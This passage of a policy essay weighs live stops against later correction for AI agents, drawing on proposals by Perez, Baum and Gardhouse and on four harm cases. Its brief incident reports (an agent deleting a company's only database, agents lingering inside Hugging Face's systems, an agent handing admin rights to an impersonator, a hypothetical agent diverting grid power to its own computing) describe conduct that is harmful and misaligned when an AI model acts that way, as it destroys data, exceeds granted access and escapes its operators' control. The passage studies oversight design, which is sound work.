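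Gardhouse and colleagues don't think the Act's reports fill the gap. Authorities receive most of their information before a product's release, and later updates can be periodic, so a report may be out of date by the time an agent causes harm. They would give regulators an ongoing view of what agents do, starting by bringing the information already collected under the Act together in the AI Office. This would make correction faster, but regulators would need enough staff to read what they receive.

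Baum and colleagues put much of the human work before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. The leader can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having the agent. Instead, she writes down rules, constraints and values for it, and says when it must hand a decision back to her. She might forbid it to discuss unpublished results and require it to pass on any message from a journalist. Afterwards, she reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and improves the rules.

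The proposal draws on research into automated machinery, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and a fast agent makes it harder. Baum and colleagues therefore emphasize planning, teaching and learning more. They add that checking actions one at a time can miss what a person wants. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A human assistant learns such priorities through training and conversation, but an agent may need them written down.

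This scheme can fail if the research leader forgets a rule, the software does not capture what she meant, the agent breaks a rule, or she misses the breach in the logs. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for any resulting harm even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This responsibility is moral rather than legal, but it would at least fall on the person who set the rules, whereas a liability sponge takes the blame for an agent that someone else configured. They acknowledge that written rules may give people only an illusion of control.

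The first part of Perez's two-part proposal is a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent. A single switch is not enough, because an agent depends on at least six things that different companies may control: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Even if the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and it may find another tool if the deployer blocks one. Each company would therefore have to be able to stop its part, and the companies would need a joint plan.

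In an emergency, a public authority could also order infrastructure companies, such as those that rent out computing power, to interrupt specific activity. No law that Perez surveyed gives an authority this power. An order would have to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire quickly unless renewed, and say what must happen before the agent can restart. Affected companies could ask for a prompt review. A joint plan matters because voluntary cooperation is fragile. When internet companies worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm from 2008, a participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything because they would have quit.

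The second part of the proposal assumes that some stops will fail. The law would require a delay before certain actions became final, though Perez would exempt actions for which waiting is itself dangerous. It would also require copies of essential records that the agent can't reach. Equipment that an agent controls would need a manual switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

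Perez's incident data support a duty to build stops. Where a stop on an agent was possible in principle but absent, it was usually because the technology was missing, so such a duty would help. But people may not use a stop even when it exists. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Delays and spare copies therefore matter too, because they help even when nobody uses the stop.

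### Four cases

In all the proposals, the right control depends on the harm. The answers to four questions about a harm largely determine which control can be most effective.

| Case | Is the harm reversible? | Does it recur? | Is it visible? | Is there time to act? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small refund errors | Mostly | Yes | In complaints and totals | Days or weeks | Correction |
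| Biased hiring decisions | Partly, until someone else gets the job | Yes | Only in comparisons between groups | Days, if rejections wait | Monitoring and correction, with a delay before rejections |
| Deletion of a company's only records | No | At other companies | Immediately, but too late | Usually none | Pre-set limits and separate copies |
| Attack on a power grid | Power returns, but deaths and some damage are permanent | Yes, in new forms | Perhaps not until the power fails | Possibly days of preparation, then seconds | Pre-set limits and live intervention |

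Suppose a retailer's AI agent issues 500 refunds a day, averaging €40, and gets one in 200 wrong. The retailer loses €100 a day, or €1,500 if the provider takes 15 days to repair the fault. If a clerk spent two minutes checking each refund, the work would take almost 17 hours a day. At €20 an hour, the retailer would pay about €333 a day to prevent €100 of errors.

A stop button doesn't suit this fault any better. Halting the agent for a day would prevent two or three wrong refunds and delay more than 497 correct ones. The retailer would also have no reason to press it after any single payment. Perez describes the same difficulty with an assistant that drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps. The retailer can rely almost entirely on later correction here, but should still keep the button, which costs little, in case a different fault makes the agent start paying everyone.

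**Biased hiring.** Perez observes that someone who contests a loan or a grade wants a person to reconsider the decision rather than halt the model. Halting makes sense once a model is found to make systematic errors. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request human review of certain adverse decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable", but this will be of little use to applicants who don't suspect a mistake.

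Comparisons between groups can reveal bias in an AI agent's rejections, and briefly delaying those rejections can make the comparisons much more useful. An employer that screens 1,000 applications a day needs about five days of data to make one. If the agent held its rejections for that long, the employer could correct any bias the comparison detected before anyone in that batch lost a job to it. Without the delay, the correction helps later applicants, but the job may already be filled for earlier ones.

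A small employer would have to rely on the provider's comparisons across many customers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these checks must continue as long as the agent is in use, because its behaviour can change with new tasks. Correction can replace constant live supervision of such an agent, but not the ability to halt it. An employer that discovers the bias should not have to keep using the agent until the repair is ready.

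**Deletion of the only records.** An agent can delete a database with one command, as the one at PocketOS did, so a stop would have to come before anyone knew it was necessary. Later correction can protect other companies, but it can't restore the deleted records. The company can only protect those beforehand. Nannini and colleagues write that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, since the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. The connection to the files should not allow deletion. An agent that summarises email, for instance, needs permission to read messages but not to delete or send them.

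If an agent has to delete things, the company can make deletions recoverable for a few days and keep an offline copy. Perez recommends testing whether the copy can be restored. Otherwise, the company might not discover that the copy is useless until it needs it. The recovery period also gives a person time to intervene, as Railway's 48-hour delay does. The law may not require any of this. Nannini and colleagues' test for real-time oversight concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, which could cover a hospital's patient records but perhaps not a shop's accounts.

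Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that monitors an energy company's industrial control systems and fixes faults by itself. If an attacker took over such an agent and used it to cut off a city's power, EU cybersecurity law would require the company to report the incident within 24 hours. The report could help other energy companies close the same security gap, but the attacker may try a different one next time, and people who depend on medical equipment at home could die on the first night.

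The preparation for an attack may take much longer than the attack. OpenAI's agents spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems before staff removed them. Live intervention is valuable during preparation because a person can investigate odd behaviour and cut off access without proof of what the intruder intends. Once the commands reach the equipment, only automatic protection, such as a limit on how much supply an agent can disconnect at once, is fast enough. If that protection failed, Perez's manual controls and minimum service would reduce the harm.

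An energy company also can't rely on a stop that the agent, or someone controlling it, can change. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they discovered the malware only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Are the first victims the test?

Correction raises a moral problem because the provider learns about a fault from the harm it does to some people, and the repair protects others. The applicants who missed out on jobs because of the faulty CV reader never agreed to take part in a test.

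Defenders of correction can reply that live stops also often come only after someone has been hurt, because the overseer has to notice a problem before reacting. A right to stop the Cruise taxi would not have helped the woman under it. Only testing and pre-set limits reliably protect the first person at risk, and both miss faults that nobody thought of.

A provider can also reduce the number of first victims by releasing its agent gradually. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. Releasing the agent to a million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them. Starting with 10,000 would harm about ten, which may be enough to reveal the fault before the full release. But if the fault harms one user in a million, the first 10,000 will probably not include a victim, so the provider won't learn about the fault from them.

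These replies are convincing when the provider can compensate the people harmed, as it can for most wrong refunds, but much weaker when someone dies. Baum and colleagues hold that the people who set an agent's rules must answer for its harms, even when they are not at fault. This would give a victim's family someone to hold responsible, but it would not justify releasing an agent with a known risk of killing someone on the ground that the provider would repair it afterwards.

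### When stopping causes harm

A stop can also hurt people. Even an escalator's emergency stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and cause falls. Perez reports that the authority put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the button, and he later died. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

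The risks are greater when people depend on the system. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts so much power to its own computing that the desalination plants fail. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which might take days to recover. Real countries depend on such plants, and in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. If an authority switched off an agent that was running the plants properly because of a false alarm, it could cause the same water shortage.

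Lawmakers have rarely considered the harm that stopping an AI system can cause. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that takes the harm from a stop into account. Someone may also misuse a stop on purpose. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

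All of this is a reason to decide beforehand how the system should stop, who may order it and what will keep running, but it is not a good reason to have no stop. The grid operator could prevent an agent from changing anything but let it keep showing readings to staff, who would take over. Pausing only the actions that depend on a disputed one would also limit the damage from a false alarm.

Later correction can also disrupt the people who use a system. A recall may disable an agent for every customer at once, including those with no replacement. An update keeps the agent running but can introduce a new fault everywhere, and the CV reader's fault itself came from an update. Providers of systems that people depend on should therefore be able to return to an earlier version, though this works only if that version is safe and still compatible with the surrounding software.

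### Too widely used to withdraw

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 affected a service with hundreds of millions of users. As AI agents become part of hospitals and banks, authorities may hesitate to issue similar orders. This problem applies to later correction as well as live stops, because withdrawal is a corrective action. It also weakens providers' incentives, because they have less to fear from a regulator that can't risk using its strongest power.

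Suppose customers gain €50 million a day from an agent, and a fault in its payment function causes €5 million of harm a day. The repair will take ten days. Withdrawing the agent for that time would prevent €50 million of harm but cost customers €500 million. If the payment function accounts for only 2% of the agent's value, disabling that function alone would prevent the same harm and cost €10 million. Only the narrower order is worthwhile.

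Authorities therefore need powers to restrict part of a system. Powers under the AI Kill Switch Act would include suspending a single pattern of use, and Perez's emergency orders would have to identify the activity that must stop. California took this approach when it kept Waymo's taxis off freeways but let them carry passengers on city streets. A narrow order works only if engineers can separate the dangerous function from the rest of the system, which may be impossible when the fault lies in the underlying model.

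The minimum service requirement would make even a full withdrawal less disruptive. If a hospital can admit and prioritise patients without AI for a week, an authority can order a dangerous agent offline without closing the emergency department. Perez adds that the authority needs such a plan for itself, so that it does not depend on the system it is trying to stop. Training staff to stay competent at work an agent normally does would be expensive, and hospitals would probably resist paying for it until an outage made the need clear.

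### Can anyone recall a downloadable model?

All of these powers work only if some company can still reach the system. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can delete it from its own website and ask other sites to do the same. This prevents some new downloads, but in practice nobody can recall every copy that people already have, because copies can run offline and their owners can pass them on.

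The law does little even about new downloads. None of the 40 laws, policies and proposals that Perez examined addresses the websites that distribute models. China requires app stores to remove certain offending apps, but the rule covers consumer products, not the models inside them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, but would have exempted copies outside their control, such as those on other people's computers.

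Correcting an agent built on a downloadable model depends on the cooperation of whoever runs it. If the recruitment company runs such a model on its own servers, it can repair or withdraw its agent as easily as with any other model. It may even find faults more easily, because it can keep an exact copy of the model from the day of the incident, which is often impossible when another company hosts the model. But a published repair reaches only those who choose to install it, and someone who wants to use the model to attack a power grid will keep the unrepaired version.

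Other companies can still make a downloaded model less useful to an attacker. A cloud company can refuse to run it, and the owner of an online tool can block its requests. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU authorities can, in certain circumstances, ask third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use an AI system. These measures do little against someone who runs the model on their own computers and attacks a target directly.

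Some researchers have proposed processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This could make it possible to stop AI systems on private computers, but it would also give whoever controlled the renewals great power over everyone who used the processors, and it would not affect hardware already sold without it. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping an agent at the processor. For now, a developer that doubts whether its model is safe has to resolve that doubt before publishing it, because neither a live stop nor later correction will reach every copy.
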